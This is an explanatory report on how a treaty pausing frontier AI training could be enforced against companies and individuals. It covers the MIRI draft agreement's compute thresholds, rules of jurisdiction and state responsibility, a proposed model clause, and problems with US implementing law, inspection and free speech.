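# Enforcing an AI research pause against companies and non-state actors, including abroad, at sea and in space

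## What a pause would forbid, who could break it, and what jurisdiction means

An AI research pause is a proposed treaty-based halt to training AI systems above a set scale, and to research that would make such training easier. Its advocates fear that developers will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. A treaty binds only the states that accept it (its parties), but states do little of this training and research themselves. Private companies run most of the large data centers and employ most of the researchers who build the leading models. A government that joins the treaty is therefore making promises to other governments about how private companies and individuals will behave. Enforcement means keeping those promises, through national law at home and through less straightforward means when the people concerned are abroad, in hiding, at sea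 or operating a satellite.

### The fullest draft

The fullest draft of such a treaty comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that argues for stopping work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains fifteen draft articles with commentary. It defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Each party would promise not to build one and to prevent anyone within its borders and jurisdiction from doing so. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate inspections and could adjust the limits, subject to a veto by either country.

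The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, the basic arithmetic a chip performs as it adjusts a model's parameters. FLOP counts the total computation in a training run, regardless of how fast the chips work. The draft bans any new run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the state must report the run in advance, with all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Runs below 10²² need no approval. Models that existed before the treaty have a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training, since many have already been released openly and cannot be recalled. These limits are low by recent standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives an estimate of about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵.

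A second limit applies to hardware. Any linked set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, is a "covered chip cluster" and must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Parties get 120 days to find, register and consolidate all such clusters. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one a well-funded university lab might own.

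The largest cluster that may legally go unmonitored, sixteen H100s, can sustain about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second if, as Scher and colleagues assume, the operator uses 8-bit arithmetic and runs the chips at 50% utilization. Running continuously at that rate, it would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years.

That margin holds only if training methods don't improve. The draft relies on an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. If that continued, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the unwatched cluster could produce it in a week. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training, since the hardware rules would otherwise eventually stop working. The restricted list covers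 better methods for training general-purpose systems, methods for spreading training across scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. The Coalition Technical Body sorts work on the list into controlled research, which continues under monitoring, and prohibited research. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis remain unrestricted.

### Why chips are easier to watch than ideas

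Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, and few firms can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center, but chips already in use are harder to track. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide, because of its size and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. The legal threshold of 16 is therefore far too low for satellites to detect reliably. Clusters of that size come to light through sales records, compulsory reporting and interviews with technicians,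 and in practice the state where the chips are located is the one that can demand these.

Ideas leave much less to inspect, because a researcher can carry a better training method across a border in her head or post it online, and nobody can recall it afterwards. A state can watch the people instead. The draft estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. It proposes interviews, monitoring of their employment and rewards for whistleblowers. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Watching a few thousand known specialists looks feasible, though it gives little protection against a capable outsider. The commentary claims only that legal restrictions would "dramatically hamper" rogue projects.

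One assumption in the draft now looks dated. Its August 2025 commentary said that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance the next generation, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. If a finished model can do restricted research, a violator may need only permission to run it. The draft acknowledges that checking how people use a model is much harder than checking whether they are training one.

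No state had accepted a binding pause by early December 2026. In July more than 1,100 AI workers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help set the pace of development; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to press headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief. In September leading technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord to police themselves, the Associated Press reported. The same month, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two governments would open talks by November. The US Treasury secretary said the talks would aim for shared testing practices, human control and a channel for warnings about serious incidents, but he did not include a limit on training (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that "we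 oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). The companies have gone further than the governments, although a company can cancel a voluntary delay at any time. Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that only law could secure general compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

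### Who could break it

Under a pause, the easiest violator to deal with would be a licensed company that stays in its home country and trains a model past the compute limit, perhaps by misreporting its FLOP count. Its government knows where it is, can send inspectors and can withdraw its license, so enforcement would fail only if the government lacked the will or competence.

A company might instead move abroad, with its chips or with only its staff and money. To guard against this, the draft would generally bar parties from selling AI chips to states outside the treaty. That ban would not cover chips those states already have or learn to make.

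A secret group poses the opposite problem. It may be a handful of engineers with a hidden cluster in a party's capital, where the police have all the powers they need but don't know where to look.

Another type of violator is a company protected by a state that either never joined the pause or joined and is covering for a favored firm. The only police who could lawfully enter the company's building answer to a government that wants the work to continue. The draft's remedies range from diplomacy and sanctions to force as a last resort. The types of violator can overlap, since a company that moves abroad to escape the rules has good reason to seek a state's protection once it arrives.

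In everyday speech all four are non-state actors, but the term has a narrower legal meaning that matters for a pause. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), which requires states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors, defines one as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in conducting the activities that the resolution covers. The test is whether the actor has lawful state authority, regardless of whether it is privately owned. The secret group therefore meets the definition, while a company that trains models under a government license or other express authorization does not, even if every other government considers its work dangerous.

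A licensed company that exceeds its license is hard to classify. The definition depends on the particular activity, so one can argue that the company has no authority for the illegal run and becomes a non-state actor for that run alone. That is a fair reading, but it applies only after the breach, and only where the company's own state had withheld permission. The Council also limited the definition to that one resolution. A pause aimed only at non-state actors would therefore not cover the companies best able to break it until they had already done so. The MIRI draft refers to "any entity within its jurisdiction", which includes both companies and secret groups, so its coverage depends on how far a state's jurisdiction reaches.

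### Three powers and five grounds

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, property and events, and lawyers divide it into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules that apply to someone, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of courts to try a case, and jurisdiction to enforce is the power to arrest, search, seize or shut down. Under the first, a parliament could make it a crime for its citizens to join a prohibited training run anywhere in the world. Under the second, its courts could try a citizen who came home, but neither power would entitle its police to raid the data center abroad.

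A state normally needs some connection to a matter before it can make law about it, and there are five usual grounds. The least controversial is territory. A state may regulate what happens on its soil, so the country that hosts the chips may always ban a training run on them. Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens, and companies incorporated under its law, wherever they go. This is the natural ground for pursuing a firm that moves abroad, though the firm can weaken it by reincorporating there and hiring locally.

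The effects ground covers conduct abroad that does substantial harm at home. American courts developed it in competition law. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America* (1945), an appeals court held that US law applied to an agreement made abroad by foreign companies if they meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did. A forbidden training run fits this ground badly, because a pause is meant to stop the run before it has any effects. The protective ground fits better. States use it against foreigners who forge their currency or spy on them from abroad, and they need not wait for damage. A government that regards superintelligence as a threat to its existence could plausibly invoke it, but other governments would worry about what else states might use it to justify in the name of security.

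Universality, the last of the five, allows any state to punish certain crimes, such as piracy, genocide and war crimes, no matter who commits them or where. Training an AI model is not one of these crimes. Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that parties might explore widening crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build superintelligence at everyone else's expense. That would require new law and wide agreement among states that do not yet agree on the danger.

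### The *Lotus* judgment

The classic statement of how these powers differ comes from a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that Turkey had no right to try a foreigner for something he did aboard a French ship outside Turkish waters. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

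The judgment rests on two propositions, and the first has held up far better than the second. The first is that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule permits it. Turkey itself had respected this limit on enforcement, since its police made the arrest in a Turkish port. The second concerns legislation and trial, where the Court left states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws to people and acts abroad unless a specific rule forbids it. Lawyers have disputed this ever since. States later reversed the result for ship collisions by treaty, and the usual view today is that a state must show a real connection, which it can do through one of the five grounds.

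This means states may legislate on a pause much more widely than they may police it. Scher and colleagues mention a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third. The first country can fine the company and freeze its accounts, and the second can arrest the employee. Both could pass laws about the chips, but neither may enter the building and cut the power without the third country's consent. The draft therefore prohibits the separate contributions, such as funding, hosting and supervising, so that each government has an offense to pursue in its own territory. If the third country stays outside the treaty, the other two can deprive the project of that company's money and that employee's labor, but the chips will remain available to other customers.

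## Wording the treaty so that it reaches private actors

The *Lotus* judgment allows states to make laws for their citizens and companies abroad but does not require them to. A government that wants to leave a favored firm alone overseas will do what the treaty requires and probably no more, so small differences in wording determine which private actors a party must pursue.

Nearly all arms control treaties reach private actors indirectly. Each state promises to prohibit and prevent an activity, passes a law that binds people and companies, and punishes offenders in its own courts. A treaty can also reach individuals directly by creating an international crime, for which a person is liable under international law even if their own country's law allowed what they did.

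### An international crime of building superintelligence

Scher and colleagues were proposing the direct method when they suggested widening the definition of crimes against humanity. Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, lists eleven kinds of act, including murder, enslavement and torture. Each is a crime against humanity only when someone commits it as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population and knows of the attack. Starting a training run does not meet this definition, and Article 22 forbids judges to extend a definition by analogy, so the statute would have to be amended to cover it.

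Adding a new crime to the Rome Statute needs the votes of two-thirds of the member states, and the amendment then binds only those that accept it. Neither the United States nor China is a member. The International Criminal Court could try an American or Chinese researcher for a training run on the territory of a member that had accepted the amendment. It would need a referral from the UN Security Council to try them for a run at home, and either country could veto that. Governments are due to negotiate a separate convention on crimes against humanity in 2028 and 2029 and could propose the new crime there, though the current draft largely repeats the Rome Statute's definition of crimes against humanity.

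The crime would also be hard to prove, because it depends on what the researcher was trying to build. Article II of the MIRI draft deals with this by presuming that any unauthorized development beyond the training limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. Governments might accept that presumption between themselves, but a criminal court could not, because Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects defendants from having to disprove part of the charge. A prosecutor could more easily prove a measurable offense, such as knowingly running a training job above 10²⁴ FLOP without approval. But many governments would balk at placing that offense beside extermination, because it looks like a grave licensing violation.

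Even a perfect definition of the crime would not reach companies, because Article 25 gives the Court jurisdiction only over natural persons (human beings), not legal persons such as companies. Personal liability could still deter the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues regard as critical to frontier work, since they would remain liable for an international crime even if they changed employer or nationality. But the Court cannot fine their employer or revoke its license, so the treaty has to rely mainly on the duties of states to control companies.

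### Five clauses and five cases

Two draft AI treaties and three weapons treaties in force show how much the wording of those duties can vary. The MIRI draft and the earlier *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) both set the initial limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. The weapons treaties are the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

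The table tests each clause on five cases, as if its ban covered AI training:

- A company in a party owns a subsidiary incorporated in a non-party, and the subsidiary trains a model above the limit there.
- A citizen of a party does the same work for a foreign laboratory in a non-party.
- A ship on a party's register carries the chips on the high seas.
- A satellite on a party's register carries them in orbit.
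- A firm in one party hires an employee in a second, who remotely runs chips in a non-party.

Non-parties host the chips in the three cases on land because a party would already have to stop the run on its own soil.

| Clause | Words that set its reach | Foreign subsidiary | Citizen abroad | Ship | Satellite | Three countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, Arts. IV and VIII | "any entity within its jurisdiction" | No | Unclear | Probably | Probably | Firm: yes. Employee: unclear |
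| 2023 compute-cap draft, Art. II(1) | "undertakes to prohibit", with no words on place or person | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Art. IV | "within the territory", "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere" | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Art. VII(1) | "natural and legal persons" at home; "natural persons" abroad | No, but the parent may not help from home | Yes | Yes | Yes | Firm and employee: yes |
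| Partial Test Ban Treaty, Art. I | "at any place under its jurisdiction or control", naming outer space and the high seas | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Ships and satellites are the easiest cases, because a state has jurisdiction over the ships and space objects on its register. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the most explicit about the sea and space. Article I requires each party to prohibit, prevent and refrain from nuclear explosions at any place under its jurisdiction or control, and it names outer space, territorial waters and the high seas. Because of the jurisdiction requirement, the article gives a party no authority over foreign ships, but it does rule out the argument that the party's duty ends at the coast. Similar wording in an AI treaty would deny that argument to a company running chips on a barge. The test ban treaty doesn't mention private persons, because only governments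 had bombs to test.

The Biological Weapons Convention reaches nearly as far without naming any location. Article IV, reproduced in NTI's *BTWC Text*, applies to a state's territory and to anything under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. "Control" covers places that a state runs but doesn't own, such as a base on leased land.

The MIRI draft's phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" could cover a citizen abroad if it includes jurisdiction based on nationality. But "within" suggests a place, and in *Banković* (2001) the European Court of Human Rights gave similar words in its convention an essentially territorial meaning, though it has since recognized more exceptions. Other parts of the draft support both readings. Article I covers development within a party's "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction extends beyond borders, while Article IX requires penalties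 only for "domestic researchers and organizations".

It is also unclear whether "entity" includes individuals. The MIRI draft does not define the word, and Resolution 1540's phrase "individual or entity" implies that the two are different things. A lone researcher could therefore argue that the word does not cover them. These problems look like drafting mistakes rather than policy choices. The drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law" and call for expert review in another version of the proposal, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

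Miotti's draft treaty doesn't settle whether a state's law must apply beyond its borders. A state could satisfy Article II(1) with a law that applies only within its territory. Article XI(3) covers developers active "under said State Party's jurisdiction", which raises the same doubt about what "jurisdiction" includes. The draft is stronger on people whom no government is monitoring, because Article II(5) requires parties to report to the Security Council any individual or group they suspect of developing highly dangerous systems, regardless of location or nationality.

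### Citizens, companies and helpers

Only the Chemical Weapons Convention expressly covers what a party's citizens do abroad. Article VII(1)(a), as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit natural and legal persons in its territory, or in any other place under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids to a state. The party must back this ban with criminal law. Article VII(1)(b) extends the ban to places under the party's control, and Article VII(1)(c) extends the criminal law to acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality".

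The first part of the obligation covers companies, but the last part does not. A chemist who makes nerve gas in a country that has not joined the convention commits a crime under his own country's law, but the convention does not oblige his country to punish his employer for what it does there. One likely reason is that many legal systems did not recognize corporate crime when governments negotiated the text. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, kept the same limit in the sample provisions of its *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010). OPCW (2024) found that only 131 states, 68 percent of the parties, had fully adopted even that much.

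For chemical weapons the omission may be tolerable, since few respectable companies want to make them. For AI it would be serious, because companies own the chips, employ the staff and keep the resulting model. Adding "legal persons" to the nationality limb would cover a company's foreign branches, which are legally part of the company, but not its foreign subsidiaries. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970) the International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed that a company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated and has its registered office, whoever owns the shares. A subsidiary incorporated abroad is therefore a foreign company, and a treaty can reach it most safely through a duty on its parent.

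The case with three countries depends on a ban on assistance, since no single country contains the whole project. Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids a state to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the convention bans, and Article VII(1) requires the state to forbid private persons whatever is forbidden to itself. The ban on assistance therefore extends to companies and individuals without a separate list. If the pause treaty used the same construction, the firm and the employee would each commit an offense in the country where they are located, whatever the law is where the chips are.

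Scher and colleagues wrote Article VIII(4) for this case, but its ban on separate contributions is addressed to governments: "Parties to the Agreement must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research". Read literally, this stops a ministry from funding the project but leaves a private investor free to do so. In their commentary, they treat the paragraph as making each state responsible for preventing such acts. A tribunal might accept that as its purpose, but the operative words do not state that duty. The paragraph also covers only research, and Article IV, on training runs, has no rule against assistance.

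The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar gap. Article III forbids transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but it bans assistance only to states, groups of states and international organizations. The Partial Test Ban Treaty bars its parties from encouraging or taking part in forbidden tests anywhere, but this too binds only governments.

### When a state answers for a company's breach

If a company exceeds the training limit despite a well-drafted clause, other parties to the treaty may claim that the company's act was legally the state's own (attribution), which would mean that the government itself violated the pause. They may instead claim that the state supervised the company poorly and so broke its separate duty to prevent the act, which is usually easier to prove.

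The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the tests for attributing conduct to a state in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under Article 5, a company's conduct is attributed to the state if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity. A firm that a government hires to inspect data centers would qualify during its inspections. A license to train models would not be enough, because it permits a business activity without delegating public power. So a licensed company can fall outside Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor even though its conduct is not attributed to the state.

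Article 8 applies when a company acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The ICJ's test for control is strict. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States because the evidence did not show effective control of the operations in which they took place. By that standard, subsidies, cheap electricity and defense contracts would not make a forbidden training run an act of the state, and neither would state ownership alone, but a ministry's order to carry out the run would.

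Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct afterwards, if it acknowledges and adopts that conduct as its own. Merely expressing approval is not enough. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, the ICJ did not attribute the initial attack to Iran, but it held that the occupation became an act of the state once Iran's leaders endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A government that discovers an illegal model, keeps it and declares it a national asset would be in much the same position.

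A government that wants to shield a firm can avoid responsibility under all of these tests by giving the firm no orders and ignoring what it does. Private activity in space is an exception, because Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states directly responsible for it. A state that ignores a firm's conduct can still breach its duty of due diligence, which requires it to take the measures reasonably available to it. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ did not attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia, but held that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and could not show that it had used any of it.

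The Court applied this reasoning to business in its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. A state is responsible for its own omission if it fails to exercise due diligence in regulating the emissions of private actors under its jurisdiction, even if it did not direct those actors. The Court listed granting exploration licenses and subsidies for fossil fuels among the conduct that may be wrongful. It called the due diligence standard stringent because the threat is grave. The seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal had reasoned similarly in 2011 about states that sponsor private miners.

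The parallel with a government that licenses or subsidizes an AI company is close, but the opinion is not binding, and the duties it applied came from climate treaties, other environmental agreements and customary law on environmental harm. No court has found a customary duty to restrain AI training. Parties to a pause treaty would not need one, because the treaty would impose the duty, and the opinion would help show what counts as a breach. The argument is much weaker against a state that has not joined the treaty.

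Due diligence also has a timing problem. Under Article 14 of the Commission's articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, and the ICJ took the same view of the duty to prevent genocide in 2007. If the treaty only required states to "prevent" forbidden runs, a party could leave its data centers uninspected for years without breaching the treaty until someone crossed the limit. With superintelligence, a complaint at that point may come too late. The treaty therefore needs duties that a state can breach before any forbidden run. The MIRI draft already has some, such as the 120-day deadline for registering chip clusters.

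### A clause that closes the gaps

Combining the best parts of the five texts, and filling the holes they share, gives something like this:

> 1. Each Party shall prohibit by law, and take all reasonably available measures to prevent, restricted activity by any natural or legal person:
>
>    (a) in its territory;
>
>    (b) in any other place under its jurisdiction or control, including ships, aircraft, installations and space objects, on or above the high seas, in Antarctica or in outer space; and
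>
>    (c) anywhere, if the person is its national, or is a company incorporated under its law or managed from its territory.
>
> 2. Each Party shall require every company described in paragraph 1(c) to ensure that the entities it controls, wherever incorporated, do not carry out restricted activity.
>
> 3. Restricted activity means any training or research that this Treaty forbids to a Party. It includes attempting or ordering such training or research, and knowingly funding, staffing, supplying, hosting or remotely operating it, wherever the chips are located.
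>
> 4. Each Party shall impose criminal penalties on individuals, and criminal, civil or administrative penalties on companies, severe enough to deter. A license from any state is no defense.
>
> 5. Each Party shall enact these laws within 120 days, inspect covered chip clusters, report suspected violations and give other Parties legal assistance. A Party that fails to do so breaches this Treaty even if no restricted activity has occurred.
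>
> 6. This Article does not permit a Party to exercise enforcement powers in another state's territory without that state's consent.

"Shall" marks a binding duty. The November 2025 MIRI draft often uses the present tense ("Each Party prohibits and prevents"), which a reluctant government could claim only describes its policy. "Prohibit by law" gives prosecutors an offense to charge, and "all measures reasonably available" sets the standard of due diligence. An absolute promise to prevent every violation would make a party liable for violations by a secret group that even a competent police force could not have found, and few governments would sign it. The standard rises with a state's means, so the United States and China would have to do far more than a country with one small data center. "Any natural or legal person" removes the doubt about "entity".

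Applying the treaty to activity on a state's own territory needs no justification. Paragraph 1(b) takes the phrase "jurisdiction or control" from the weapons treaties. It also names specific places, as the Partial Test Ban Treaty does, and adds Antarctica because no state has generally recognized sovereignty there. Paragraph 1(c) extends the Chemical Weapons Convention's provision on nationals to companies. The phrase "managed from its territory" is meant to cover a firm that reincorporates in a non-party state but keeps its executives at home.

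Paragraph 2 puts the duty for a foreign subsidiary on its parent company, over which the party clearly has authority. The host country may still object that a foreign government is running its companies from abroad. That objection has some merit, but without this rule a company could escape the pause by incorporating a subsidiary abroad.

In paragraph 3, "forbids to a Party" follows the chemical convention's method of extending a state's own duties to private persons. The list of contributions comes largely from the MIRI draft, but it applies to everyone rather than only to governments. The paragraph also covers attempts, because the OPCW's legislation kit treats them as seriously as completed offenses. "Knowingly" protects bank clerks and electricity suppliers who don't know what they are contributing to. It will also let some willfully ignorant investors escape liability, so negotiators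 might prefer "knowingly or recklessly". "Wherever the chips are located" settles the case involving three countries.

Paragraph 4 offers a choice of company penalties to accommodate countries without corporate criminal law. The sentence about licenses stops a non-party from selling immunity. That sentence is also the harshest part of the clause, since a citizen who has lived abroad for twenty years could break his home country's criminal law by doing a job that is legal where he lives. A transition period or an exemption for long-term residents abroad would soften this, but the exemption would create a new loophole.

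Paragraph 5 fixes the timing problem by making neglect itself a breach. Its deadline for registering chips comes from the MIRI draft, and its duty of legal assistance comes from the chemical convention. Without that duty, prosecutors in the firm's country might never see evidence held in the employee's country. Paragraph 6 restates the *Lotus* limit on enforcement, because governments that accept laws with such long reach will want written assurance that foreign police cannot come onto their territory to enforce them.

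## Binding companies through national law

An American prosecutor cannot charge a company under a treaty until Congress passes a law to carry it out (implementing legislation). The US Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The United States had promised by treaty to obey judgments of the International Court of Justice, but Texas could ignore one because Congress had never made the promise enforceable in American courts. Some other constitutions make treaties part of national law automatically, but even there a criminal court will usually want a statute that defines the offense and sets the punishment.

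### What the law must contain

The statute needs an offense that a jury can apply, such as knowingly starting, funding or operating a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Broader wording is risky because courts may read it narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the American chemical weapons statute against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the door and car of her husband's lover. The statute's definition of a chemical weapon was broad enough to cover them, but the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to reach a local assault.

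The limit will also have to change. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the Coalition Technical Body can change a limit immediately, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. American courts might not enforce a limit set this way. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court refused to treat later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, as binding law. The court saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make law for Americans. The statute should therefore require a national agency to adopt each new limit by emergency regulation.

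Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need a license, and the statute has to make that license conditional on approval from both the American and Chinese inspectors. This would let a Chinese official veto a California company's training run. Congress would dislike that, and a court might reject it on the same grounds as in the ozone case. The risk would be lower, though still real, if an American agency issued the license and treated a missing approval as a reason to refuse it.

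The agency must also check how much computation a company uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on companies' own figures. Meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. In the meantime, inspectors could use compute accounting, a method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The operator logs what its chips do, inspectors rerun some of the work to check the log, and the operator must show that too few chip-hours remain for an illegal run.

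At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data center with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its operator would have to account for about 96 percent of them to rule out such a run. If a violator could spread the run over a year, the operator would have to account for 99.7 percent. A run of 10²² FLOP would take the same data center only 17 minutes, a gap too short for inspectors to notice in the log. Compute accounting could therefore expose a forbidden run, but inspectors would have to look at individual jobs to find smaller unlicensed ones.

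These checks start from a register of chips. The MIRI draft would require owners to report the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in every covered cluster, updated every 90 days. Owners would need approval before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until the Coalition Technical Body certified its destruction. National law has to put these duties on the owner, often a cloud company rather than the developer, and make a false entry an offense. Cloud companies already keep much of this information for billing, according to Ansari. But a customer can split a run among several of them, so the agency must combine their records. Investigators would have to find any undeclared clusters.

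Inspectors also need the legal power to enter sites. The MIRI draft gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site after the Executive Council calls a challenge inspection, which is a visit to check a specific suspicion. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), most American businesses can turn away an inspector who has no warrant, although a judge can approve a routine inspection without evidence of a crime. When the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it required a criminal warrant, based on probable cause, for a challenge inspection that the owner resists. A day leaves little time to persuade a judge, especially if the evidence comes from a foreign intelligence service that wants to keep its source secret. Licensed sites are easier to inspect because the license can require permanent access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations two inspectors at each commercial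 nuclear plant, as Scher and colleagues note.

Penalties must reach both the company and the officers who run it. The American chemical weapons statute allows imprisonment for any term of years for knowingly breaking the ban. It set a civil fine of up to $25,000 for refusing an inspection. An AI executive would fear the prison term, but the company could easily afford the fine.

The last part of the statute protects whistleblowers. The MIRI draft covers employees, contractors, suppliers and their families, forbids retaliation, and voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation. Scher and colleagues worry that paying informants would look like bribing citizens to betray their countries. That worry is weaker when the informant reports a company to her own government. The US securities regulator already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects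 in large cases.

### How long the United States took

The United States supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and had plenty of capable lawyers, yet it took years to apply the convention to its own companies. It ratified on 25 April 1997, and declarations about its chemical industry were due that July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. Congress did not pass the implementing act, which let the government demand declarations and on-site access from private companies, until 21 October 1998. President Clinton divided the work among agencies on 25 June 1999. The Commerce Department issued rules for companies on 30 December 1999, 979 days after ratification and about eight times the 120 days proposed for a pause.

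The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999. It moved some of those inspections to other countries, which resented having their companies inspected more than American ones. Under an AI pause, rivals would have a stronger complaint, because American companies could train several generations of models during a delay of that length.

Britain avoided the problem by passing its Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996 and ratifying the convention the following month. A pause treaty could likewise require each state to have its law ready before becoming a party. Governments would take longer to join, but none could receive the benefits of membership while its companies were still free to do the training the treaty prohibits.

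Many states have taken far longer than the United States. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) shows that on 31 July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, 130 of 193 members had laws covering all seven basic measures, which include prohibitions, penalties and application to nationals abroad. Another 36 had laws covering some of them, and 27 had either passed no law or not reported one. The totals vary slightly between OPCW documents because states report their own status and sometimes correct their answers. In 2021 the OPCW counted 118 members with complete laws, so the number has grown by about three a year. At that pace the remaining 63 would need another 21 years.

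All but one of the convention's 193 members have named a national authority, which is evidently easier than passing a law. A pause could work for a while even if countries with few AI chips were slow to legislate, but those countries would attract companies looking to relocate.

### Research bans and seized chips

American courts would probably treat a ban on training like other industrial regulation, because it controls what people do with machines. But a ban on research can stop people from publishing ideas, which the First Amendment protects much more strongly.

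The nearest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954. It treats information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel as "Restricted Data" unless the government releases it. This applies even to information that a private person works out without seeing any secrets, so lawyers call it "born secret". Scher and colleagues cite the act as a precedent for their own research controls.

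The main court test of this doctrine was *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). The magazine planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article because he feared grave and irreversible harm. About six months later, another publication printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule, so it set no binding precedent.

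*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* had the opposite outcome. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government treated publication as an export that needed a license. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction imposed before publication). The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent, though another appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

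AI research is largely mathematics and code, so the free-speech objection is serious. The MIRI draft restricts publishing and even teaching prohibited research, and lets an international body change which research is prohibited. Someone writing about faster training might not know whether the paper was legal and would keep quiet to be safe. The *Progressive* case also concerned a specific weapon, whereas the danger from a faster training method depends on what other people later do with it.

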